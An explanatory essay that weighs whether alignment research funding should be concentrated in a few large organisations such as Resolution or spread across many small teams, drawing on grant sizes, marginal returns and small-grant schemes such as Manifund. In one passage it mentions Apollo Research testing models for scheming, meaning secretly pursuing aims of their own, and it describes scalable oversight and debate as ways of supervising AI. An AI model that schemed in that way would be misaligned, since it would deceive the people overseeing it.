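# Should alignment research funding go to a few large teams or many small ones?

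## The choice that funders of alignment research face

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies fund it, and they have far more to spend in 2026 than they had three years earlier. Each funder can concentrate its budget, giving larger shares to fewer recipients, or disperse it, giving smaller shares to more. Funders in other sciences face the same choice, and most of the evidence on it comes from metascience, the empirical study of how people fund and do research. That evidence is mainly about university science, especially biomedicine, so it may not apply to alignment.

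Alignment projects vary in subject and cost. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute describes three projects it supports. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of advanced AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. The optimiser's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict and steer what training produces. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists' project probably costs little beyond salaries. The other two also need compute, the computing power used to train, run or study AI models.

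Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also includes policy work, model testing and defence against misuse. Most published funding totals cover AI safety as a whole, so they overstate what alignment research receives.

### Who pays

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It supplied well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety through 2024, according to an estimate cited in 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. (Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.) Smaller funds include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and small groups.

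The best-documented government programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from public, philanthropic and corporate backers. By February 2026 new backers had raised the total to £27 million. The programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's staff assessed all of them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. They helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, or about one in thirteen of the original applications. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the winners work in eight countries and promises a second round. That round now looks doubtful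 because the programme's site, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

One way AI companies fund alignment research is by employing their own researchers, and outsiders can't easily find out what this costs. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field last updated in January 2025, put the safety teams of four companies at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The figure came from multiplying guessed headcounts by guessed salaries and then doubling the result to cover overheads. It is now out of date, and no comparable newer estimate seems to be public. Whatever the current total, this part of the field's money is concentrated because it stays inside a handful of companies.

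The companies also give money to outsiders. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its own staff are best placed to do research that needs a great deal of compute and frontier models (the most capable at a given time), while independent teams can explore ideas that fit no single company's plans. A separate OpenAI fellowship pays stipends to outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Companies also pool money through a fund set up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing a little over $5 million, some of them for work on biological and cyber threats that falls outside alignment.

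### The range of grants

Grants at the bottom of the range in late 2026 contain no cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. Such credits let a researcher who already has a salary run experiments, but they cannot pay for staff.

The Alignment Project's grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, with optional compute and advice from the institute's researchers. Its £27 million fund covers 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each, or about $600,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution. Established nonprofits can receive far more. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), which is about as large as the Alignment Project's whole fund.

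At the top of the range, Coefficient committed $160 million in July 2026 to Resolution, a month-old nonprofit, to give rigorous alignment research resources closer to those of the leading AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. The base alone would pay for the Alignment Project's 60 grants about three times over, and the full sum is 3,200 times the largest Thinking Machines award.

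A funder can make many small grants and still spend most of its money on a few large ones. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, whose data run to 2024, gives a median AI safety grant of $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's average grant was $1.67 million, more than six times its median, which means that a few big grants took most of the money. Grants were smaller then, so these medians are no guide to what an applicant might get now.

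### Money spent and money promised

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours got the 2025 figure directly from Coefficient before it was published. Its best guess is that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

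Much larger sums may follow from two sources. One is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in that report, 5% of the company would be worth about $75 billion. These pledges are for charity in general, and their value changes with the share price.

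The other source is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, nearly all of it equity in OpenAI or rights to more, and awarded about $41 million in grants that year, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million of that, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). In Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair had promised in the spring of 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion within a year, and it has gone a long way towards doing so. The foundation has also committed $25 billion, with no end date, to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience.

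It is unclear how much of this will reach alignment research. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Zaremba, the head of the foundation's AI resilience programme, lists the programme's four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and model safety. At the time, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the programme. The model safety area includes alignment, independent testing and industry standards. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was still advertising for a "founding grantmaker" to run that area (*Program Officer, AI Model Safety*).

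Forecasts of total giving are even larger, but less precise. Nan Ransohoff, whose estimate 80,000 Hours cites, expects Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation to give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes once both companies are public. Berger projects roughly $40 billion a year. If 3% of the lowest of these figures went to AI safety, it would match everything Coefficient planned to spend on the field in 2026. Nobody has committed that 3%, but a funder deciding in late 2026 has reason to ask how it would use several times its present budget, and whether the teams it already supports could use the money.

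### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People who argue about the concentration of funding often conflate four things that can vary independently: the size of a grant, the size of a research team, the number of organisations funded and the number of funders.

The size of a grant does not determine the size of the teams it supports. Resolution's grant is very large, but the organisation plans to spread it over several interacting research areas, and the base funding includes a small budget for regranting, in which a recipient passes money on to researchers elsewhere. One large grant can therefore support many small teams. Small grants can also support a large team, since ten grants of £1 million can pay for as many researchers as one grant of £10 million. Evidence that small teams do more original work would not by itself show that funders should make small grants.

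The answer changes again if we count organisations. Silverstein and Ganguli's project is a small one inside a very large university. Two teams in the same organisation can save money by sharing engineers, security and computing equipment. They may also come to share a director's opinion of which ideas are promising, and a funder that wants independent attempts at a problem would then get fewer of them than there are teams.

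The number of funders matters because each might judge a proposal differently, but a simple count can overstate how independent they are. Sixteen bodies back the Alignment Project through one shared selection process, and OpenAI stated that its contribution would not influence the choice of projects. A rejection there is in effect a single judgment made for all sixteen. Some funds also depend on other funds for money. In 2022 about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income came from Open Philanthropy. The expected new wealth carries a similar risk. Stan points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If a dozen new foundations held only Anthropic shares, they could all run short of money in the same month.

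### Average and marginal return

A team's average return is its total research output divided by its total funding. Its marginal return is the extra output from one more dollar. Funders with money left to give need to know the marginal return, and a team with a higher average return than another can have a lower marginal return.

Suppose a large team spends $10 million a year and produces 40 useful results, while a small team spends $1 million and produces 3. The large team averages 4 results per million dollars and the small team averages 3. Suppose also that another $1 million would yield only 2 more results from the large team, because its best people are already fully occupied, but 3 more from the small team, because it could hire a second group as good as the first. A funder that went by the averages would give the extra million to the large team and get one fewer result.

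A fixed cost, the money a team must spend before it can produce anything, can reverse the answer. If the small team must spend $3 million training its own model before its next project produces a result, an extra $1 million would produce nothing there, while the large team would produce 2 results with it. An extra $5 million might favour the small team again. The marginal return depends on the size of the grant as well as on who receives it, which is one reason people who agree about the facts of a case can still disagree about the grant.

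Funders can roughly estimate a team's average return from its track record, but they can't observe what the team would have produced with more money. Counting results also gives a minor finding the same weight as a breakthrough. Much of the dispute over grant size is about how to estimate marginal returns from this indirect evidence.

### The positions

Supporters of a few large teams argue that some of the most important alignment work needs more staff, compute and engineering than small grants can pay for. Supporters of many small teams reply that nobody yet knows which approach will succeed, so funders should support groups that start from different assumptions. Advocates of lotteries doubt that reviewers can rank good proposals reliably, and want them to reject the weak ones and draw lots among some or all of the rest. Others would match the size of the grant to the problem, funding a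 large team where fixed costs are high and small teams where a few people with a good idea can make progress.

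## The case for a few large teams

The fullest recent case for a large alignment organisation comes from the founders of Resolution, which was started in June 2026 by members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the leaders of Timaeus, a small nonprofit that an early grant had helped start. The institute's team had run the Alignment Project, which spread money over 60 small projects. Geoffrey Irving, who heads Resolution's research, was the institute's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The founders know small teams and small grants from experience, but they wrote their argument as advocates, to attract staff and donors.

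In their launch post, the founders of Resolution call their aim "higher confidence". Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, they want to have reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will continue in situations that nobody could test. They do not think any single line of research is likely to provide this, so they plan to pursue several at once, and they argue that these will do better inside one organisation than in separate ones.

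### The grant and Coefficient's reasons for it

Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million six weeks after its first conversation with the founders, according to Resolution's July 2026 announcement. The founders had initially hoped for $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient is the only funder so far. Its conditions for the last $52 million concern hiring and compute, not research results, so that money depends on whether Resolution can use it, which is easier to check than whether the research is working.

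At launch, Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, but it seems to have sped up since. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff*, an AI-generated summary of a job advert from July, gives a target of more than 60 staff within six months. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists salaries of $236,000 to $930,000 a year for researchers who work in person, depending on their level. Sixty people at $346,000, the second of the five pay levels, would cost about $21 million a year, so the $108 million base could cover their salaries for five years. If Resolution spends the base faster, much of the difference will probably go on compute.

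The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, a funder, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that "where we have high conviction, we want to bet big from the start". The post gives two reasons for hurrying, which are that AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and that a wave of new philanthropic money may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient values money received today more than the same amount in two years.

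Both are good reasons to spend soon, but they apply to small teams as well, since a team of four also needs time to grow to eight. The "high conviction" is what favours a single large grant. Resolution had no results of its own yet, so Coefficient must have relied mainly on its opinion of the founders and their plan. However, the post says that not every organisation should grow, and Coefficient also launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of new AI safety organisations.

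### Research areas that fill each other's gaps

The founders argue mainly that different areas of alignment research can supply what the others lack. Their main example combines learning theory, which Timaeus studied, with scalable oversight, which was one of Irving's subjects.

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a model picks up from its training and when. Timaeus works on a branch called singular learning theory. Many settings of a neural network's parameters can fit the same data equally well, and the theory uses the geometry of those settings to explain which kind of solution training arrives at. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone can still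 tell which side has the better argument.

Learning theory might help developers find the moments in training when an intervention will change a model's behaviour, but they cannot use it to decide what behaviour to aim for. The founders compare this to knowing where the knobs are without knowing how to set them. Scalable oversight could define the target behaviour, because the judge's decisions reward some behaviour and discourage the rest.

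For debate, theorists can sometimes prove that honest argument wins at equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy. But that proof is of little use if training never reaches the equilibrium. Combining learning theory with game theory might show which equilibria training can reach.

The founders also point to researchers on heuristic arguments, who try to explain what a model knows and to estimate how likely it is to do something rare. These researchers keep producing conjectures in complexity theory that people who work in the field for other reasons might be able to settle. An obstacle that one group notices may also affect other groups that are unaware of it.

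Suppose that two research programmes each have a 10% chance of full success and a 40% chance of partial success, and that their results are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds fully is 19%. There is also a 16% chance that both succeed partially, so if two partial successes can be combined into a full one, the total rises to 35%. But separate organisations would sometimes combine their results too. If they did so half the time, their chance would be 27%, and putting both programmes under one employer would add 8 percentage points instead of 16. These numbers are invented, but the case for a merger depends on how much it would improve on what separate organisations would achieve, and nobody has measured that.

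The founders' history is evidence for both sides. The Timaeus researchers and the institute's alignment team found the link between their subjects while they had different employers, so they did not need to merge to find it. But after trying to work together from separate organizations, they concluded that they would get further by merging.

### Frequent exchange when time is short

The founders' reason for removing it is that they think science moves fastest when very able people work in the same building and talk regularly. If groups in different organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have had six exchanges. Weekly conversations would give them about 150.

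People with different employers can still share a building, so a funder that wants more conversation between small teams can pay for desks in a shared workspace. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a permanent one for people from across AI safety, with talks and workshops, according to its job advert *Operations Coordinator*. Another of its adverts, *Senior Business Operations Generalist*, puts attendance at more than 250 people a week, several times Resolution's planned staff. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs a smaller space in Berkeley with 40 members, according to its advert *People Operations Generalist*. Resolution's main office is in the same city.

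Resolution will not have everyone in one building either, since some of its researchers work from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. But it pays much more for in-person work. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists $346,000 for an in-person engineer and $208,000 for a remote engineer at the same level, although some of that difference presumably reflects the cost of living in Berkeley.

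Unlike a landlord, an employer can assign a learning theorist and an oversight researcher to the same problem for three months. It can also remove some of their reasons for holding back half-finished work, because they no longer compete for the same grant. Separate teams can do something similar with joint projects and joint funding, but they have to negotiate each one. A contract is probably enough when the useful combination is already known, but a common employer helps more when researchers have to try many combinations to find a useful one, which is the situation the founders describe.

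### Security and access to frontier models

AI companies now keep some of their most capable models from general release for long periods. The founders expect that outside researchers will need good security before a company lets them use these models, and that in some cases the company won't be free to decide alone who gets access. Security is largely a fixed cost. If adequate protection cost $2 million a year, five organisations of 12 staff would spend $10 million in total, while one organisation of 60 might spend little more than $2 million.

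Several independent teams could share a secure facility, with one set of guards, machines and rules. But the company that owns the model would have to trust every team in it, and a leak from one could end access for all. A single employer is simpler because it can screen and discipline all the staff and sign one agreement. Resolution hopes to share its tools for automating research with other organisations, but its founders say it is unclear how that would fit with the security needed for full access to frontier models. Shared security is one of the hardest savings on their list to reproduce by contract. It matters only for research that needs restricted models, and a mathematician proving theorems about debate may not need them.

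### Engineering that small nonprofits cannot afford

Several nonprofits work on alignment theory, but Resolution's founders point out that none has yet changed how developers build the largest models. They attribute this partly to a lack of engineering. Turning a theoretical idea into something a developer could adopt takes experiments and software. The founders also intend to automate much of their research, which needs more software.

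A small team would struggle to match Resolution's pay. The Alignment Project's average grant of about $600,000 would cover one of Resolution's $346,000-a-year engineers for less than two years, with nothing left for the researchers the engineer was meant to help. Small teams can offer less, but they would be competing for engineers with both Resolution and AI companies.

Small teams could get some of this engineering in other ways. Once someone has written a good tool, other groups can copy it at almost no cost, and a funder could pay one group of engineers to serve many teams. Compute is even easier to divide, as Thinking Machines' small awards of credits show. Resolution plans to buy compute for small and medium-sized experiments and explicitly rules out large training runs, so it doesn't need compute that only a very large organisation could afford. In-house engineers, however, follow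 the research from day to day and can rebuild a tool when the question changes, which would be harder for an outside group with twenty clients.

Small theory groups at the existing nonprofits have not yet influenced frontier models, but this does not establish that larger groups would have. As the founders say, no large theory group had existed, so there is no record to compare.

### Raising and giving out large sums

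The founders think donors will give more readily to one large organisation than to many small ones. If the early work goes well, they are preparing to ask for at least $1 billion, ten times their original target.

Funding a few large teams would suit Coefficient Giving, which committed $352 million to AI safety and security in August 2026 alone and says staff time is the main limit on its growth. If $160 million were split into grants of the Alignment Project's average size, it would fund about 270 of them. Coefficient's staff would have had to read about 3,500 applications to make that many grants at the Alignment Project's acceptance rate of one in thirteen.

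Small requests can still be approved quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. A very large grant takes less of the funder's staff time per dollar, but partly because some of the work moves to the recipient. Somebody at Resolution still has to decide which people and projects get the money. Resolution already needs a system for dividing compute among its researchers, and one of its founders offers trainees the chance to improve it in *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a page for the MATS research training programme. A funder could hand over the same work by giving a lump sum to an intermediary that makes small grants, as the Alignment Project's sixteen backers did. Easier fundraising is an advantage for Resolution, but it comes from how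 donors work and is weak evidence of where research would go best.

### The costs of many small nonprofits

An older, more general argument does not depend on Resolution's choice of subjects. Many organisations in and around AI safety have fewer than twenty staff, and critics think this wastes effort in ways that donors rarely see.

One disadvantage of many small teams is inflexible staffing. When an urgent project comes up, a manager at a large organisation can move five suitable people onto it within days. If those people work for five nonprofits, each with its own mission and promises to funders, nobody has the authority to bring them together. Someone who wants to try different work for a few months may have to resign and go through a long application.

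Large teams also avoid duplicating management work. Every nonprofit needs accounts, payroll, legal advice, IT and a board. A founder with a good research idea can spend months on these, often without much talent for them. Board members usually have other jobs and may give the role little attention, so five small organisations can have five weak boards. One large organisation would instead have a full-time manager whose own superior checks the work.

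Small nonprofits are also fragile. Many live from one grant to the next, which puts off experienced people who want parental leave, a stable income and a chance of promotion. They can also be hard to close. A large organisation that ends a project can move the staff to another one, but the leaders of a nonprofit with one project must dismiss everyone, including themselves, so they have a strong motive to believe it is still worthwhile. If one funder turns them down, they may apply to two more while their best staff leave.

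Much of this can be fixed without mergers. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity handles payroll, accounts and legal duties for several projects that otherwise run themselves, usually for a percentage of their income. Grants that last three years instead of one would make small teams more secure. Lending staff between teams would help with staffing, though both employers and often their funders have to agree each time. The ability to reassign staff quickly is the benefit of large teams that most clearly requires a common employer.

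Large organisations have their own risks. A lawsuit or scandal in one project can damage all the others, and an organisation with a single funder, as Resolution has for now, can lose all its funding if that funder withdraws. A donor who admires only two of an organisation's five research areas also cannot easily support those two alone, because managers can respond to the donation by moving unrestricted money to the other three.

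### Resolution's replies to the objections

The founders accept that small teams have strengths, including focus, leaders with strong opinions, distinct cultures and little time lost to coordination. They hope to keep these through what they call a federated structure, in which a handful of research directors will each run an area, with substantial control over its direction, culture and hiring, and report to Irving. The founders say that safety research inside AI companies has settled on too few approaches, and they admit that the same could happen to them.

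How well the structure protects variety will depend on what happens when a director and Irving disagree. A director who controls hiring but has to ask for compute is less independent than the head of a separate nonprofit with its own grant. The choice of directors also matters because the founders expect it to determine which areas Resolution covers. The range has already widened. The launch post's list included areas from learning theory to game theory, and by September Resolution was hiring for a philosophy programme on subjects such as what honesty means for a model. Philosophers need little compute or engineering, so Resolution must be employing them for the exchange of ideas.

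The grant seems to have drawn little public criticism, and most commenters on the launch post at LessWrong, a discussion site, welcomed it. One found it interesting that Resolution would be developing "a unified outlook on the overall task of alignment". The commenter seems to have meant this as praise, but a funder worried about everyone making the same mistake could take it as a warning. At least one other group, RESI, has chosen to pursue theory separately. RESI is a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, and it intends to define safety precisely and then design systems that provably meet the definition.

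Resolution's founders have responded to the objection that a very large organization will take money from smaller groups. They say they will recommend those groups to funders, publish openly by default and pass on some of their own grant. At launch they said only that they might explore regranting, but Resolution now plans to split a small regranting budget between outside research and infrastructure that the whole field uses. Regranting would let researchers with detailed knowledge choose the recipients. It would also make Resolution a funder of teams it competes with for staff, and a team that thinks Resolution's approach is mistaken might hesitate to apply.

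Resolution may recruit researchers whom other teams need, and its founders have no full answer to this problem. They say that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found teams is one reason funders do not spend more, and add: "We may contribute to this shortage by attempting to recruit the same people." When Resolution hires someone from a team of five, the field gains only what that person achieves beyond what they would have achieved in their old job, and it loses whatever the other four can no longer do. Resolution also does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. The founders concede that this may hurt early-career researchers and have asked for ideas, such as positions similar to university postdocs. High salaries could also attract mathematicians, philosophers and engineers who do not yet work on alignment, and hiring them would let Resolution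 grow with less harm to other teams.

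## The case for many small teams

Resolution's founders worry that they will take scarce researchers away from small teams. Marius Hobbhahn saw the opposite problem in 2023, when his new organisation, Apollo Research, attracted many more good candidates than it could employ. Apollo tests AI models for scheming (secretly pursuing aims of their own). He thought the applicants from that one hiring round could have staffed a handful of new organisations, and he concluded that AI safety needed more of them. He admitted that having just founded one made him biased.

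### More good people than jobs

Hobbhahn guessed, without a firm method, that there were between 2 and 20 suitable people for every job in the field. For the low figure, he counted only people who could contribute within a month of starting. For the high one, he included those who would need up to six months and a decent mentor. Some of the people without jobs lived on grants and did research alone, but he thought few people with a family or an established career would take that risk.

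If there really is a surplus of good people, the field loses little when an organisation fails. Its staff would otherwise have done no safety work, or would have helped a company build more capable models, and they can take what they learned to another team. Most of Hobbhahn's argument depends on this point, which holds only while the surplus lasts. If a new team's founders would otherwise have led projects at an established organisation, the field loses those projects.

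Hobbhahn thought new teams could help even if, as some people believed, the field was short of research ideas and mentors, not organisations. He argued that a new team could spend its first year replicating other people's work or taking on projects that established groups had no time for, and that its own ideas would follow. He wrote that great mentors "don't fall from the sky", because people learn to lead research by leading it. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year. One of his two examples of research that he thought deserved at least $500,000 was Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, which grew into Timaeus.

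Magdalena Wache agreed with Hobbhahn. Wache had previously favoured expanding existing organisations because they already had managers and offices, but conversations with their staff suggested that growth was harder than it looked. Large organisations are difficult to manage and slow to change direction. A manager who can reassign five people within days may need a year to change what sixty people are doing. Wache also noted that companies tend to press staff to work longer hours instead of hiring more part-timers, which suggests that coordinating extra people takes a lot of work.

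Hobbhahn thought that existing organisations could increase the field's staff tenfold every four years, but that tenfold growth every two years would require new organisations. Apollo has grown from eight people to about forty in roughly three years. This roughly fivefold increase is close to the 5.6-fold increase that the slower rate would give over three years, and far below the 32-fold increase that the faster rate would give.

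Money was also short in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards so far that it would have turned down 28% of its grants from 2022, according to its *April 2023* (2023). Since then, some of the young organisations that Hobbhahn called promising have become large. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026.

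EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, now argues that organisations are scarcer than money and good founders are hard to find. This supports Hobbhahn's conclusion but complicates his reasoning, since someone who could do useful research in a team may not be able to start one. Graduates of training programmes also seem to find work more easily now. Hobbhahn hoped that organisations would one day hire at least half of MATS graduates as soon as they finished the programme. MATS now reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security, although that figure includes people who took a long time to find a job. MATS still rejects more than 90% of applicants.

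### How small grants are made

The Long-Term Future Fund was for years the main source of small grants. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Individuals could apply at any time without belonging to an organisation or knowing anyone at the fund. Its part-time managers spent most of their week on research, policy or running organisations, so they judged proposals in fields they knew from their own work.

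The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's managers have other work they consider more valuable, and that some of their favourite grants, such as those to individuals and companies, created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. The old managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform expected to handle about $20 million in its first round. Evaluators there rank projects, and each donor decides whose rankings to follow. The rest will help start the Transformative AI Fund, whose full-time staff expect to make grants typically below $150,000.

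Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, gives individuals regranting budgets, which ranged from $50,000 to $400,000 in 2025. A regrantor chooses a project and usually explains the choice in public. Manifund then checks that the grant is legal and fits its mission before sending the money. No committee has to agree, so a regrantor can act on private knowledge. For example, Evan Hubinger, who gave the most to Timaeus in 2023, had already mentored its co-founder Jesse Hoogland at MATS.

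Manifund claims that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". A researcher making grants for the first time may personally know two or three excellent candidates, while a professional who has already funded fifty projects has moved on to weaker candidates or to fields they know less well. Professionals are also short of time. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. While working on AI policy grants at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them.

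Another recent scheme, grantmaking.ai, is a public database of projects that need funding. Its first round, in July 2026, offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. Applicants who met the 13 July deadline for priority review could expect a decision by 28 July. Most of each application was public, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away as they chose. The remaining $900,000 could pay for between 18 and 180 grants.

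These schemes are less independent than they look. The three people who reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai, Ryan Kidd, Marcus Abramovitch and Gavin Leech, have all been Manifund regrantors, and Kidd and Abramovitch both contributed to the 2023 grant to Timaeus. Manifund also handles payments for grantmaking.ai. A researcher who failed to impress these reviewers could apply to several schemes and still be assessed by the same people.

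### The successes

Timaeus began as a plan for six months of research. Its first funding was $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors in August 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 later that year. Coefficient gave it $3.5 million in two grants in 2025. Timaeus merged into Resolution in June 2026.

Two smaller grants from July 2023 supported interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Neuronpedia received $2,500, its first outside money, when it was still an idea for a game. It later became a set of open-source tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Joseph Bloom, who had been doing research alone for six months, received $25,000 to continue for another six. Bloom released the widely used software library SAELens and collaborated with Neuronpedia, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

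MATS also started small. Alexander Berger, quoted by Hazell, says Coefficient made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, then a student-run side project. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy at the time, and the earliest grants it listed under the name MATS totaled $195,000 and followed other support in May 2021. So either the $250,000 went to a forerunner or Berger has the date wrong. The first cohort had five fellows. Coefficient gave a little over $1 million for the second, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each.

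MATS is a good example of a successful small grant, but it is little evidence in favour of small funders, because the money came from the largest funder in the field. A funder with a billion dollars can still make a $250,000 grant if it has the staff to find the right students.

### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what its Timaeus grant would be worth if charities sold shares. It assumes that Timaeus sold the same percentage of itself every year, so that its value rose in proportion to the money it raised. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Resolution raised $160 million in 2026, and Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million. Manifund considers this share cautious because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The increase from $599,700 to $32 million is 53-fold, so Manifund's $143,000 grant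 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

The comparison with the $5.2 million regranting budget depends on how much of Resolution's grant we count. If we count only the guaranteed $108 million, the increase is 36-fold and the stake is worth about $5.15 million, slightly less than the regranting budget.

The calculation also leaves out dilution, the reduction in earlier investors' share of a company when it issues new shares. If Timaeus had sold 10% of itself in each of the three years after 2023, Manifund's share would have shrunk by 27% and its stake would be worth $5.6 million, even counting the full $160 million. At 20% a year, the stake would be worth $3.9 million. That is still 27 times the original grant, so Timaeus would remain an extraordinary investment, but it would no longer pay for everything else.

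More seriously, the calculation measures fundraising. Coefficient committed the $160 million before Resolution had any results, so the sum reflects what one funder expected. A start-up's share price is also a forecast, but its investors lose their own money if the profits never come. If Coefficient had given the same people $80 million for the same plan, Manifund's return would have halved, even though Timaeus's discoveries would have been the same. Funders also had much more to give in 2026 than in 2023, which would have raised the apparent return on almost any team that survived.

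The $143,000 may not have made much difference to whether Timaeus existed. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review for Manifund, Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway. Hoogland said the grant let the team start months earlier and was fairly sure it helped with later fundraising, because other funders could see who had backed the work and why. A few months' head start is valuable if time is short, but far less valuable than creating an organisation that would not otherwise have existed.

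Research results would be better evidence. Richardson reports that Timaeus and its collaborators published many papers and confirmed one of their main ideas, that models go through important, abrupt changes during training. But Richardson worked for Manifund and described their own understanding of the research as shallow. The evidence for Neuronpedia is stronger, because researchers at two leading AI companies chose to use its tools. However, several later donors paid for most of the work, and the regrantors who put in $2,500 were backing a different product.

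### The other grants

Manifund chose its success stories after seeing how its grants turned out. One of its staff asked Claude to rank all its past regrants, then published six of the top eight, counting Neuronpedia and Bloom as one. Grants to those six totaled about $740,000, or 15% of the $5.1 million that Manifund's regrantors have given away. The six include a newsletter about China and a researcher's work on AI consciousness, neither of which is alignment research.

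Donors can learn little from a list of winners about the other 85% of the money. Suppose that one AI safety project in a hundred becomes a great success, whoever chooses it. A fund that picked 201 projects at random, the number Manifund's regrantors have backed, would have an 87% chance of including at least one great success. It could then cite a success much like Timaeus without having shown any skill. EA Funds says it expects most early grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to do enough good to justify the rest. This strategy may be sensible, but donors can check it only by counting the cost of every grant and comparing the results with those of other funders.

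Richardson discussed three grants that seemed a poor fit for regranting, which is more than most funders publish. The three grants totalled $550,000, almost four times the Timaeus grant. One regrantor gave $250,000 to a project at an organisation he ran. Another gave $200,000 for a confidential project at Epoch AI, a research group that already had large funders. Manifund thought well of some of these recipients, but the grants did not help unknown teams get started.

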